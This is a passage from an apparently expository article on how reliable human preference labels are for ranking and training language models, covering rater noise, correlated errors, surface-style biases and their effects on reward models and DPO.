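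That ratio probably exaggerates the effect of curation. A Chatbot Arena prompt almost always has a single vote for a given pair of models, so its win rate can only be 0 or 100 per cent, and ordinary disagreement between voters looks like variation between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per question, which averages out some of that disagreement. Lee's other results are less favourable to MT-Bench, which has a smaller median margin (0.285 against 0.321) and a slightly larger share of close pairs. The example with coding prompts shows that curation can greatly reduce the number of votes needed, but Lee's data don't show how large the reduction was here. Curation also changes what is measured, because a win rate of 74 per cent on selected prompts is weak evidence of how often users would prefer the model in general.

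### What a majority of raters can do

The rule above concerns models. Training data needs a verdict on each pair of outputs, and developers often try to improve it by taking the majority vote of several raters. If M raters (an odd number) are each right with probability p and make independent errors, the majority is right with probability

P(majority right) = Σ C(M, k) pᵏ (1 − p)^(M − k), summed over every k greater than M/2

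where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of M. As long as p is above one half, this probability approaches 1 as the panel grows, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem. The growth is slow for weak raters. When each is right 55 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right about 59 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 84 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 270 raters for a single pair.

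The calculation fails if raters make the same mistakes. Suppose each rater is right 64 per cent of the time on most pairs, but only 34 per cent of the time on the 30 per cent of pairs where the worse answer looks more polished. The average is still 55 per cent, and a majority of five is still right about 59 per cent of the time. But a majority of 101 is right only 70 per cent of the time, and adding more raters doesn't help, because the panel is now almost certain to be wrong on the misleading pairs. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a panel grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which a typical member is more likely to be wrong than right.

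Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, give an example in which students judged from images whether blood cells were cancerous. When only 10 per cent of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, and majorities of three, five and seven missed even more. In most of the other conditions, where individuals were right more often than not, majorities did better.

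Correlated errors don't have to be strong to do damage. In the example with polished answers, the correlation between two raters' errors is only about 0.08. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for the number of independent raters whose vote share would vary as much as that of the actual panel:

effective raters = M / (1 + (M − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two raters. With a φ of 0.1, even 1,000 raters are worth only about ten. Kohli applied the formula to tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nine language models were worth about two independent judges. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8, which implies a φ of roughly 0.08 to 0.17, so a human panel of any size would be worth at most 6 to 12 independent raters. This may flatter the human raters, because Kohli took the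 majority of 100 people as the correct answer, and a mistake shared by most of them would count as correct.

Comparisons between models are also less precise when one person casts many votes. In the study of stories by GPT-5 and GPT-4o, the wide interval around the result implies that the seven raters' 140 votes carried about as much information as 32 independent ones. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found a similar effect in a large set of toxicity ratings, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. They simulated two models, one with random errors in 30 per cent of its answers. Telling the models apart by accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the batches and 2,500 when it kept each batch's raters together.

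Lee found almost no correlation between Chatbot Arena votes, but only compared votes on the same prompt. Nearly every prompt had just one vote per pair of models, so Lee could hardly have detected any correlation this way. Lee also didn't test for correlation from frequent voters or widely shared tastes.

### Two groups of raters, one ranking

A ranking of models can stay largely the same even when raters disagree about individual answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each comparison, and the two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1 per cent of them.

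Each group had only two raters, so a disagreement left no majority. Jha therefore looked separately at the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. Even on these comparisons, which were probably easier than average, the two groups gave different verdicts 23.6 per cent of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2 per cent of the time. Yet both groups' labels produced the same ranking of the six models. The ranking also stayed the same on the full dataset under three of the four rules Jha tried for settling split votes.

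Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Many of the disagreements raised a model's win rate on one prompt and lowered it on another, so they largely cancelled out over thousands of comparisons.

The order survived partly because some of the models were far apart. Two neighbouring models swap places only if the switch moves the lower one up, relative to the higher one, by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that this relative movement has a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so the closest neighbours, 0.8 points apart, had a 38 per cent chance of swapping.

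Larger leaderboards have smaller gaps between neighbouring models. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, neighbours would be about 2.2 points apart and each neighbouring pair would have a 19.5 per cent chance of swapping. The chance that at least one of the nine pairs swaps would then be 1 − 0.805⁹, or about 86 per cent. With 20 models it would be 99.97 per cent.

For six evenly spaced models, the same method gives 28 per cent, and Jha got the same figure by resampling the real comparisons. Jha takes this match as support for the larger figures, but the real models were unevenly spaced, with gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. For those gaps, the method gives about 60 per cent. The match is therefore partly a coincidence, and the estimates for larger leaderboards are rough. A swap is also a small change. On the ten-model leaderboard, one or two pairs of neighbours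 would typically trade places, while the best and worst models would stay far apart.

### When a ranking survives unreliable labels

Random errors increase the number of votes needed to rank models but don't change the order the ranking converges on. If a quarter of all votes are flipped at random, a true win rate of 56 per cent becomes 53 per cent. The better model still wins, but confirming it takes about 2,900 votes instead of 731. A rough ranking needs less data. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of speech generators in Indian languages, found that 100 to 200 raters were enough to put five to seven systems in nearly their final order, although small gaps between neighbouring systems remained uncertain.

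Spreading votes over many prompts also gives a more accurate ranking than collecting repeated votes on fewer prompts. Suppose a model's win rate averages 56 per cent but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points. One vote on each of 1,000 prompts leaves every individual label unreliable, but estimates the average win rate with a standard error of 1.6 points. Ten votes on each of 100 prompts give a standard error of 2.8 points, about the same as 300 votes on separate prompts.

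The order of two models is unreliable when the gap between them is very small. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the votes with the most influence on a ranking. Removing just two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both of those votes, the second-placed version had lost to a much weaker model. Losing two votes at random would almost never matter, but the result shows that the two versions were practically tied. On MT-Bench, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues attribute this greater stability to MT-Bench's expert raters and careful prompts, but it also ranks only six models, and the top two may have been further apart.

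More votes can't correct a bias that favours one model over another. If raters like long answers, a model that writes at length gains on every prompt, and a larger sample only makes its undeserved lead look more certain. The choice of raters can have the same effect, as when trained and general readers preferred opposite texts in the experiment with literary prose. Jha estimates that any two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5 per cent chance of swapping ranks when a different group of raters judges them. The first and tenth models on Arena's leaderboard are less than 4 points apart, so if their win rates depend on the raters as much as those in MultiPref did, a different group of voters could reorder any two of the top ten.

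## What does a preference label record when the rater sees no difference in quality?

A rater who must choose between two outputs will pick one even if neither seems better. Tang and colleagues found that voters on chatbot sites often declare a draw when they can. Without that option, their choice may depend on chance, an answer's position on the screen, its length or formatting, or its confident tone. The rater may also have a real preference unrelated to the instructions, such as a liking for jokes when the instructions ask only about accuracy. The label does not show which of these factors determined the choice.

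### Can raters say what decided their choice?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and people explained their choices by citing differences between the stockings.

Wu tested whether raters' explanations of preference labels are any better. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for their reasons presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They noticed only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps. One participant, who had chosen an answer about why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus, was shown one in which Lucifer was itself a planet and praised it as "specific and accurate".

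The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the rater had a preference, let alone of what it was based on. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. Participants saw only one answer on the second page, so someone with a good reason for choosing might have forgotten which text was which. Some may also have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40 per cent showed some awareness of it during or after the task.

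### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

Survey researchers have studied this problem since the 1960s. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions correlated poorly with their own earlier answers to the same questions. He concluded that many had no opinion and had answered only because someone asked. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work found that offering "I don't know" as an option changes the distribution of answers a great deal.

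A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told that it has a 10 per cent mortality rate. They care about survival, but the wording affects how much weight they give it.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply both ideas to RLHF. They argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences at all before working on better ways to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of response:

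| Response | What produces it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | Show the same item again later and look for large swings |
| Constructed preference | The rater judges by whatever stands out at the time | Ask for the same thing in different words |
| Measurement artefact | The task is confusing, or the rater isn't reading carefully | Reverse the order of the outputs, or look for high marks on obvious failures |
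| Genuine preference | The rater has a fairly stable view | Check that the answer survives changes of time, wording and order, and fits the rater's other answers |

The tests can't detect when raters understand the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer with perfect consistency. Detecting the difference requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups answer the same items.

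Ghafouri and colleagues expect raters to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and think non-attitudes are more likely when the question is ambiguous or concerns values. Their argument plausibly extends to pairs of strong, nearly equal outputs, since neither response is clearly better, but this is an inference because they did not study such pairs.

### The same greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100

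Their first analysis used PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored, and the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. In 44 of these, the prompt, reply and model were identical.

One person said "Hello" to a chatbot, received the same friendly greeting three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 89 and 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including these two. They classified 14 as constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that reply balanced or evasive. They classified four of the other cases as measurement artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

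These numbers don't measure how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers only classified cases in which the scores disagreed. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes. They matched the prompt and reply but not the rest of the conversation, which may have affected some scores. Someone who uses a 100-point scale erratically might still choose consistently between two greetings shown side by side.

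The second analysis used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

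Raters as a group also scored the first reactor request about 15 points higher than the second. The wording could explain this gap, as the researchers believe, but "ignoring alarms" may also have suggested worse intentions. The ratings were inconsistent only if the two requests were equivalent, and a single researcher judged that they were.

### The verdicts that flipped

In the paper, removing the more inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of PluriHarms requests. To measure inconsistency, the researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in that person's ratings of random sets of requests. They then repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as "harmful".

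The appendix gives lower figures. Compared with drawing five raters from the whole pool, drawing them from the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 per cent), and drawing them from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 per cent, so the headline figure may combine both comparisons.

A bigger problem is that careful judgement can look like inconsistency on this measure. Li and colleagues wrote requests that ranged from harmless to dangerous. Suppose one person rates five requests about self-harm 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because the requests differ in danger, while another rates all five 90 because the subject is alarming. The first person's ratings vary more, so that person scores as less consistent, even if each would repeat their own ratings exactly a month later.

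This could also explain why the more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take that gap as evidence that unstable raters are too permissive, but some of the "consistent" raters may have given high ratings to everything on certain subjects. The flipped verdicts show that the choice of raters matters when only five people judge each request, but not that the excluded raters had no real opinions. The researchers say it is also unknown whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model.

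### Assured tone and factual errors

Surface features have been easier to test because researchers can change them directly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, then marked factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves.

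| Style of answer | Outputs in which crowd workers found a factual error | Outputs in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' figures are rough, since they checked only about 60 outputs in each style and knew the purpose of the experiment. But the rate at which crowd workers reported errors fell by two thirds from the cautious to the assertive answers, and the researchers' checks showed no sign that accuracy improved. Other crowd workers' ratings of overall quality correlated strongly with assertiveness (0.68), although this may be partly because better answers also sound more assured.

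Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested how much raters care about mistakes compared with length and grammar. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, with different lengths and deliberate errors, and edited the answers by hand where necessary. Crowd workers judged 5,280 pairs, and 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries judged 200 of them. The researchers turned the choices into Elo ratings:

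| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct facts but poor grammar, about 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The major errors were obvious. One answer, for example, recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Crowd workers still rated long answers with such errors 55 points above short correct ones, equivalent to about 58 per cent of the vote if a tie counts as half. The experts' ratings give the same long answers about 31 per cent. Crowd workers weren't choosing at random, though, since they preferred a correct answer to a false one of the same length.

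The raters might have noticed the errors and decided that detail mattered more. Wu and Aji tested this by asking for separate judgements of accuracy, helpfulness and language. On accuracy alone, crowd workers gave almost the same rating to short answers with major errors (955) and short correct ones (963). Most of them apparently missed the errors or didn't check the facts.

### Surface features in votes on current models

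Both experiments used models from 2023. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied newer models, including GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. After excluding ties, they estimated how each feature of an answer was related to its chance of winning, controlling for which models had written the two answers.

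An increase of one standard deviation in the use of bold text was associated with 11.0 per cent higher odds of winning, compared with 16.8 per cent for a more varied vocabulary and 8.3 per cent for length. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, these odds correspond to win rates of 52.6, 53.9 and 52.0 per cent. Position made no difference overall, as the first model won 49.94 per cent of the votes. Position could still have influenced individual voters, because those who favour the left would cancel out those who favour the right.

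These are correlations, and a good writer may use bold text to make a complicated answer clearer. Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether adjusting for formatting brought the site's ranking closer to the results of seven tests of model ability that don't use human votes. The match was slightly worse on all seven, though none of the differences was statistically clear. Voters may therefore prefer formatted answers partly because those answers are better. Separating the effect of formatting from that of quality would require an experiment that changes the formatting but not the content.

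Even a weak cue can decide a near-equal pair. In Thurstone's model, suppose the worse output has a more polished style that adds an amount b to its perceived quality:

P(better output chosen) = Φ((Δ − b) / (σ√2))

When the true gap in quality is 2σ, raising b from 0 to 0.3σ reduces how often raters choose the better output from 92 to 89 per cent. When the gap is only 0.1σ, the same increase reduces it from 53 to 44 per cent, so most labels favour the worse output.

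### Is a variable preference still information?

Someone who chooses output A over output B in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, equivalent to a score difference of 1.1 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. Economists' models of choice treat such variation as normal, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on such a preference can be reasonable. Li and colleagues go further and treat disagreement between raters as evidence that their values differ. In their data, for example, people who had experienced more abuse online gave higher harm ratings. Personal traits and their combinations explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in ratings, but most of the total variation came from differences between the requests, which raters' traits alone can't explain, so the figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement between raters reflects their values.

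Ghafouri and colleagues object that the same 75 per cent can arise in different ways. One rater may weigh real strengths and weaknesses a little differently each time. Another may always choose A under three wordings of the question and B under a fourth. If each rater judges the pair twice under the same wording, the first will pick the same output 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), and the second will do so every time.

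Repeated judgements can separate other cases too, if the researcher also changes the order or the suspected cue. The table shows how often a rater would pick the same output twice:

| What decides the choice | Same order again | Order reversed | Same order, lengths made equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always the output on the left | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| The longer output, otherwise chance | 100% | 100% | 50% |
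| A 75% preference based on content | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| A firm preference based on content | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Simply repeating a comparison can be misleading, because a rater who always clicks on the left looks more reliable than one with a weak but real preference. Raters may also remember their first answer, so the second judgement has to come much later.

Making the same choice twice on one pair is very little evidence that a rater wasn't guessing, because a guesser would repeat the choice half the time. By the sample-size rule for comparing two models, distinguishing a repeat rate of 62.5 per cent from 50 per cent with 90 per cent power would take about 170 repeated pairs.

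Developers can't tell from repeated comparisons whether a rater's preference is the one they wanted. A rater who always picks the shorter answer may be avoiding work or may sincerely value brevity, and would give the same labels either way. If the instructions ask for the most accurate answer, the rater is wrong to choose by length for either reason. If they ask which answer the rater would rather receive, valuing brevity is a valid reason to pick the shorter one.

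## How much can a model learn from labels on nearly equal outputs?

Labels on nearly equal outputs are often close to random, but a model can still learn from them if there are enough. How many it needs depends on how a single label affects the model.

### What one label changes

A reward model's loss on one comparison is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry formula, not the rater's noise that σ stood for earlier. If s is the difference between the two scores, the slope of the loss with respect to s is −(1 − σ(s)). Training moves against this slope, so it raises s in proportion to 1 − σ(s), the probability the model gave to the opposite label.

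A label's push on the scores is 0.5 if the model scores both outputs equally, 0.05 if it already scores the chosen output three points higher, and 0.95 if it scores the rejected output three points higher. Labels that contradict the current scores therefore have the most influence, whether they are right or wrong.

The change in the model's parameters also depends on the texts:

gradient = −(1 − σ(s)) × (∇r_chosen − ∇r_rejected)

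Moving the parameters in the direction of ∇r raises an output's score. If the two outputs are almost the same text, their directions nearly cancel out, and the label changes the parameters very little. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives DPO's gradient, which has the same form. Each step raises the probability of the chosen text and lowers that of the rejected one.

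### The cost of random errors

Suppose output A is better than output B, but raters label the pair wrongly with probability ε. Now let s be A's score minus B's. A correct label contributes a slope of σ(s) − 1 and a wrong one contributes σ(s), so the average is

(1 − ε)(σ(s) − 1) + εσ(s) = σ(s) − (1 − ε)

At the start of training, when the model scores both outputs equally and σ(s) is ½, this comes to −½(1 − 2ε), compared with −½ without errors. Random errors therefore multiply the useful signal by 1 − 2ε.

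The noise doesn't shrink with it, because every label still pushes the score by ½ in one direction or the other. Over n labels, the useful signal adds up in proportion to n(1 − 2ε), while the random part grows only with √n. Keeping the same ratio between them requires

labels needed ∝ 1/(1 − 2ε)²

| Labels that are correct | 1 − 2ε | Labels needed for each error-free label |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.90 | 1.2 |
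| 80% | 0.60 | 2.8 |
| 65% | 0.30 | 11 |
| 55% | 0.10 | 100 |
| 51% | 0.02 | 2,500 |

The number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the labels' error rate, so a developer needs 36 times as many labels at 55 per cent accuracy as at 80 per cent. This is equivalent to the sample-size rule for comparing two models, because 1 − 2ε is twice the preference margin δ. In Thurstone's model, if the quality gap shrinks from the size of a rater's noise to a tenth of it, the number of labels needed rises by a factor of about 85.

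The factor of 36 assumes that the labels have the same amount of random variation in both cases. This is roughly right when a model learns about one feature among many, because any single feature explains only a few of the raters' choices. If raters label the same pair repeatedly, the more accurate labels also vary less, and the ratio is closer to 56.

Even with unlimited labels, random errors compress the scores. At 80 per cent accuracy, the average loss stops falling once A is 1.39 points ahead, and at 55 per cent, once A is only 0.20 points ahead. In practice, most pairs receive a single label, and the loss on such a pair keeps falling as the chosen output's score rises, even if the label is wrong. A large model that sees the same data repeatedly can therefore memorise the errors. In *Llama 2*, the paper on Meta's chatbot, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) trained their reward models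 on the data only once because longer training could lead to overfitting.

Systematic errors can make the signal negative. In the earlier example of a polished but worse output, raters chose the better output only 44 per cent of the time. For such pairs, 1 − 2ε is −0.12, so the model learns to prefer the worse output.

### Why an even split can be informative

A standard result in statistics seems to contradict this calculation. Suppose an output's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as accuracy and brevity, and the model has to learn the list of weights, w. For a given pair, let x be the list of differences between the two outputs' features. A rater then prefers the first output with probability p = σ(w·x), where w·x is the weighted sum of those differences.

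Let y be 1 if the rater picks the first output and 0 otherwise. The log-probability of the rater's choice has the gradient (y − p)x with respect to the weights. Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down unknown quantities, is the average of this gradient multiplied by itself. Since (y − p)² averages p(1 − p), the information in one comparison is

p(1 − p)xxᵀ

where xxᵀ is a grid of the products of the feature differences. The factor p(1 − p) is greatest at p = ½, where it is 0.25. It falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9 and to 0.01 at p = 0.99. On this measure, the comparisons that split raters evenly look like the most valuable ones.

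The other factor, xxᵀ, explains the apparent paradox. Raters may split evenly because the outputs don't differ in any feature that matters, in which case x is zero and so is the information. They may also split evenly because one answer is more accurate and the other is shorter. The model can then learn from the labels that raters give the two differences equal weight, but not whether that weight is large or small. Learning that requires pairs that differ in accuracy alone or in brevity alone.

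When outputs differ in only one feature, p approaches ½ and x approaches zero as the difference shrinks. The table assumes that the feature has a weight of 1.

| Raters who pick the better output | Difference x | p(1 − p) | Information, p(1 − p)x² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.248 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.160 | 0.31 |
| 92% | 2.44 | 0.074 | 0.44 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.010 | 0.21 |

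A pair on which 80 per cent of raters agree carries about 31 times as much information as one on which 55 per cent agree, close to the factor of 36 from the noise calculation. Pairs on which about 92 per cent of raters agree are the best for learning how much a single feature matters. More obvious pairs are less useful because almost any positive weight on the feature would predict the same labels.

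Pairs of nearly equal outputs help a model learn only if the outputs differ in some feature and the labels reflect that difference. Raters who click at random also split evenly, but their choices don't depend on how the outputs differ. If a fraction ε of labels are flipped at random, the information in an evenly split pair is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)².

Outputs from one model may differ less than a developer would like. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had each of 25 models answer 100 open-ended prompts 50 times, then measured how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers to different prompts. Asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river. A label on two river metaphors can teach a model about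 phrasing, but not whether people would prefer a different image. The similarity measure is crude, since two medical answers with different doses would also score as nearly identical. Meta tried to get more varied pairs for Llama 2-Chat by taking the two answers from different versions of the model.

### True, perceived and predicted gaps

Calling two outputs "close" can refer to any of three gaps between them. The true gap is the difference in quality by a stated standard. The perceived gap is the difference the rater notices, which determines how reliable the label is. The predicted gap is the difference between the scores the model currently gives them, which determines how much training on the label changes the model.

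These gaps can differ widely for the same pair. If one of two medical answers gives the wrong dose, the true gap is large, but a rater who misses the error may see no gap. A reward model might already score the correct answer higher because it has learned from other labels to recognise the error.

| | Model scores both outputs about equally | Model puts the better output three points ahead |
|---|---|---|
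| Rater clearly sees which is better | Reliable label, push of 0.5 | Reliable label, push of 0.05 |
| Rater sees no difference | Push of 0.5 in a random direction | Push of 0.05 towards the better output or 0.95 towards the worse one |

The most useful labels come from pairs that a rater can easily tell apart but the model can't. Coin-toss labels on a pair that the model already ranks correctly do harm, because they push the model towards the worse output by 0.45 on average and gradually erase a distinction it had learned. This harm matters most when the model can detect errors that its raters miss.

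### Reward models trained on human ratings

Touvron and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on perceived gaps in quality, because Meta's raters graded how much better the chosen answer was. The first row of the table shows how often the final helpfulness reward model scored the rater's chosen answer higher on held-out comparisons. The other rows come from a separate test of the loss.

| Reward model | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
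|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final helpfulness model | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Test, no margin | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% |
| Test, small margin | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% |
| Test, large margin | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% |

The 54.7 per cent doesn't mean that the reward model was nearly guessing, because the labels it had to match were unreliable too. If a fraction a of the labels are correct, the model is right with probability b, and their errors are independent, then

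2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

With agreement of 54.7 per cent, the left side is 0.094. If, for example, 60 per cent of the labels on these pairs were correct, the model would have been right about 73 per cent of the time.

The same formula gives a rough upper limit on how much more the clear labels are worth. For "significantly better" pairs, the left side is 0.614, or 6.5 times as large as for unsure pairs. If the model were equally skilled on both kinds of pair, the whole difference would come from the labels, and one clear label would be worth about 43 unsure ones. The model is probably less skilled on close pairs, so the true ratio is probably smaller.

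Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chatbot, but they don't test this directly. Accuracy on similar answers also matters, because Meta used the reward model to pick the best of several answers sampled from the same chatbot, and many of those were probably close in quality.

The margin term was an attempt to use the strength of each preference. It changes the loss to

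loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In the large version, the margin m is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The small version uses 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0. If the chosen answer scores one point higher, the gradient has size 0.27 under the ordinary loss and 0.88 with a margin of 3. The model therefore has to score a clearly better answer much further ahead before the gradient becomes small.

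The margin produced gains of at most 1.6 percentage points, and almost none for the closest pairs. It also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Touvron and colleagues thought could be a problem for reinforcement learning, which can be sensitive to how scores are distributed.

Meta dropped the margin for its next generation of models, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Raters still graded their preferences on four levels, but Meta used only pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" to train the reward model and for DPO. Discarding the other pairs is reasonable given the noise calculation, since labels that are barely better than guesses add little signal and may carry a bias towards style. But the paper doesn't compare models trained with and without the discarded pairs, so it doesn't show how much information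 they contained.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained reward models on close pairs alone. They first trained ten reward models on all of a dataset released by Anthropic, which contains human-labelled conversations with an AI assistant. They then sorted the pairs by how much higher the models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one, on average, split them into ten equal groups, and trained a new reward model on each group.

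Models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on a separate test set. In these groups, the ten models had scored the rejected answer higher, and many of the labels were probably wrong. Models trained on the next two groups, where the average difference was near zero, were correct about 50 per cent of the time. In one such pair, a user asked for an outdoor running routine. One answer asked what kind of running the user was interested in, and the other asked what kind of programme they wanted. The remaining groups produced much better models, but the group with the largest differences was not the best. The loss quickly fell to zero when training on that group, and the researchers think the model had learned superficial patterns.

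Despite this result, near-zero pairs may still contain some information. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 54.4 per cent of such pairs in the test set. If GPT-4 were always right, the label error rate ε would be 0.456 and 1 − 2ε would be 0.088. A group of roughly 16,000 training pairs would then carry about as much signal as 125 error-free labels, which is too little to train a good reward model. The sorting also used gaps predicted by models trained on the same labels, so it doesn't show what the raters perceived.

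### What DPO learns from small and large gaps

Because DPO trains the language model directly, a weak preference can have a large effect on what the model writes. An output's score in DPO is β × log(its probability under the trained model / its probability under the starting model), where the developer chooses β. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55 per cent of the time. With enough labels, training would put A's score 0.20 points above B's. At a β of 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3, the log odds of A over B must rise by 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. If raters prefer A because they like bold text, the model learns to use much more of it.

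Most recent DPO experiments on preference gaps take their labels from reward models instead of people. For *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had a model write 200 answers to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They built 21 training sets from pairs of answers at different points in the range of scores, and trained four models on each set. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The benchmark's length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

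Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, reached a win rate of 48.2 per cent after training on the best set, in which the chosen answer scored two standard deviations above the prompt's average and the rejected answer two below. With the same chosen answer but a rejected answer one standard deviation above the average, the win rate was 34.6 per cent. Pairing the answers with the highest and lowest of the 200 scores, the widest possible gap, gave a win rate about three points lower than the best set did.

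The small-gap set was weaker training data for two reasons that this experiment can't separate. The texts were probably more alike, and the reward model was more likely to have ranked them in the wrong order. Even so, none of the 21 sets made a model worse than it was before DPO.

Pan and colleagues also used a reward model to supply the labels, but found that the gap mattered much less. They trained a different model of similar size on sets that varied the gap and the quality of the chosen answer separately. The scores in the table come from their reward model, and a less negative score means a better answer.

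| Average score of chosen answer | Average gap to rejected answer | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers raised the win rate by only 1.4 or 0.8 points when the chosen answers were identical, while using better chosen answers raised it by 8.7 or 7.1 points when the gaps were similar.

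Imitation explains much of this, because DPO raises the probability of the chosen text, so the model can learn from a better answer much as it would from an ordinary training example. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues kept good chosen answers fixed and used the model's own latest outputs as the rejected ones. The win rate was 37.6 per cent, against 35.8 per cent after training the model only to reproduce the chosen answers.

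The two studies are easier to reconcile if the gap between paired answers has to reach a certain size before the pair becomes useful, and matters much less beyond that. Pan and colleagues suggest something similar. Even the smallest gaps in their study may have been large enough. Their answers also came from several different models, so their pairs probably differed in more features than those of Xiao and colleagues, who sampled every answer from the model they were training. The two reward models use different scales, so comparing their scores directly can't test this explanation.

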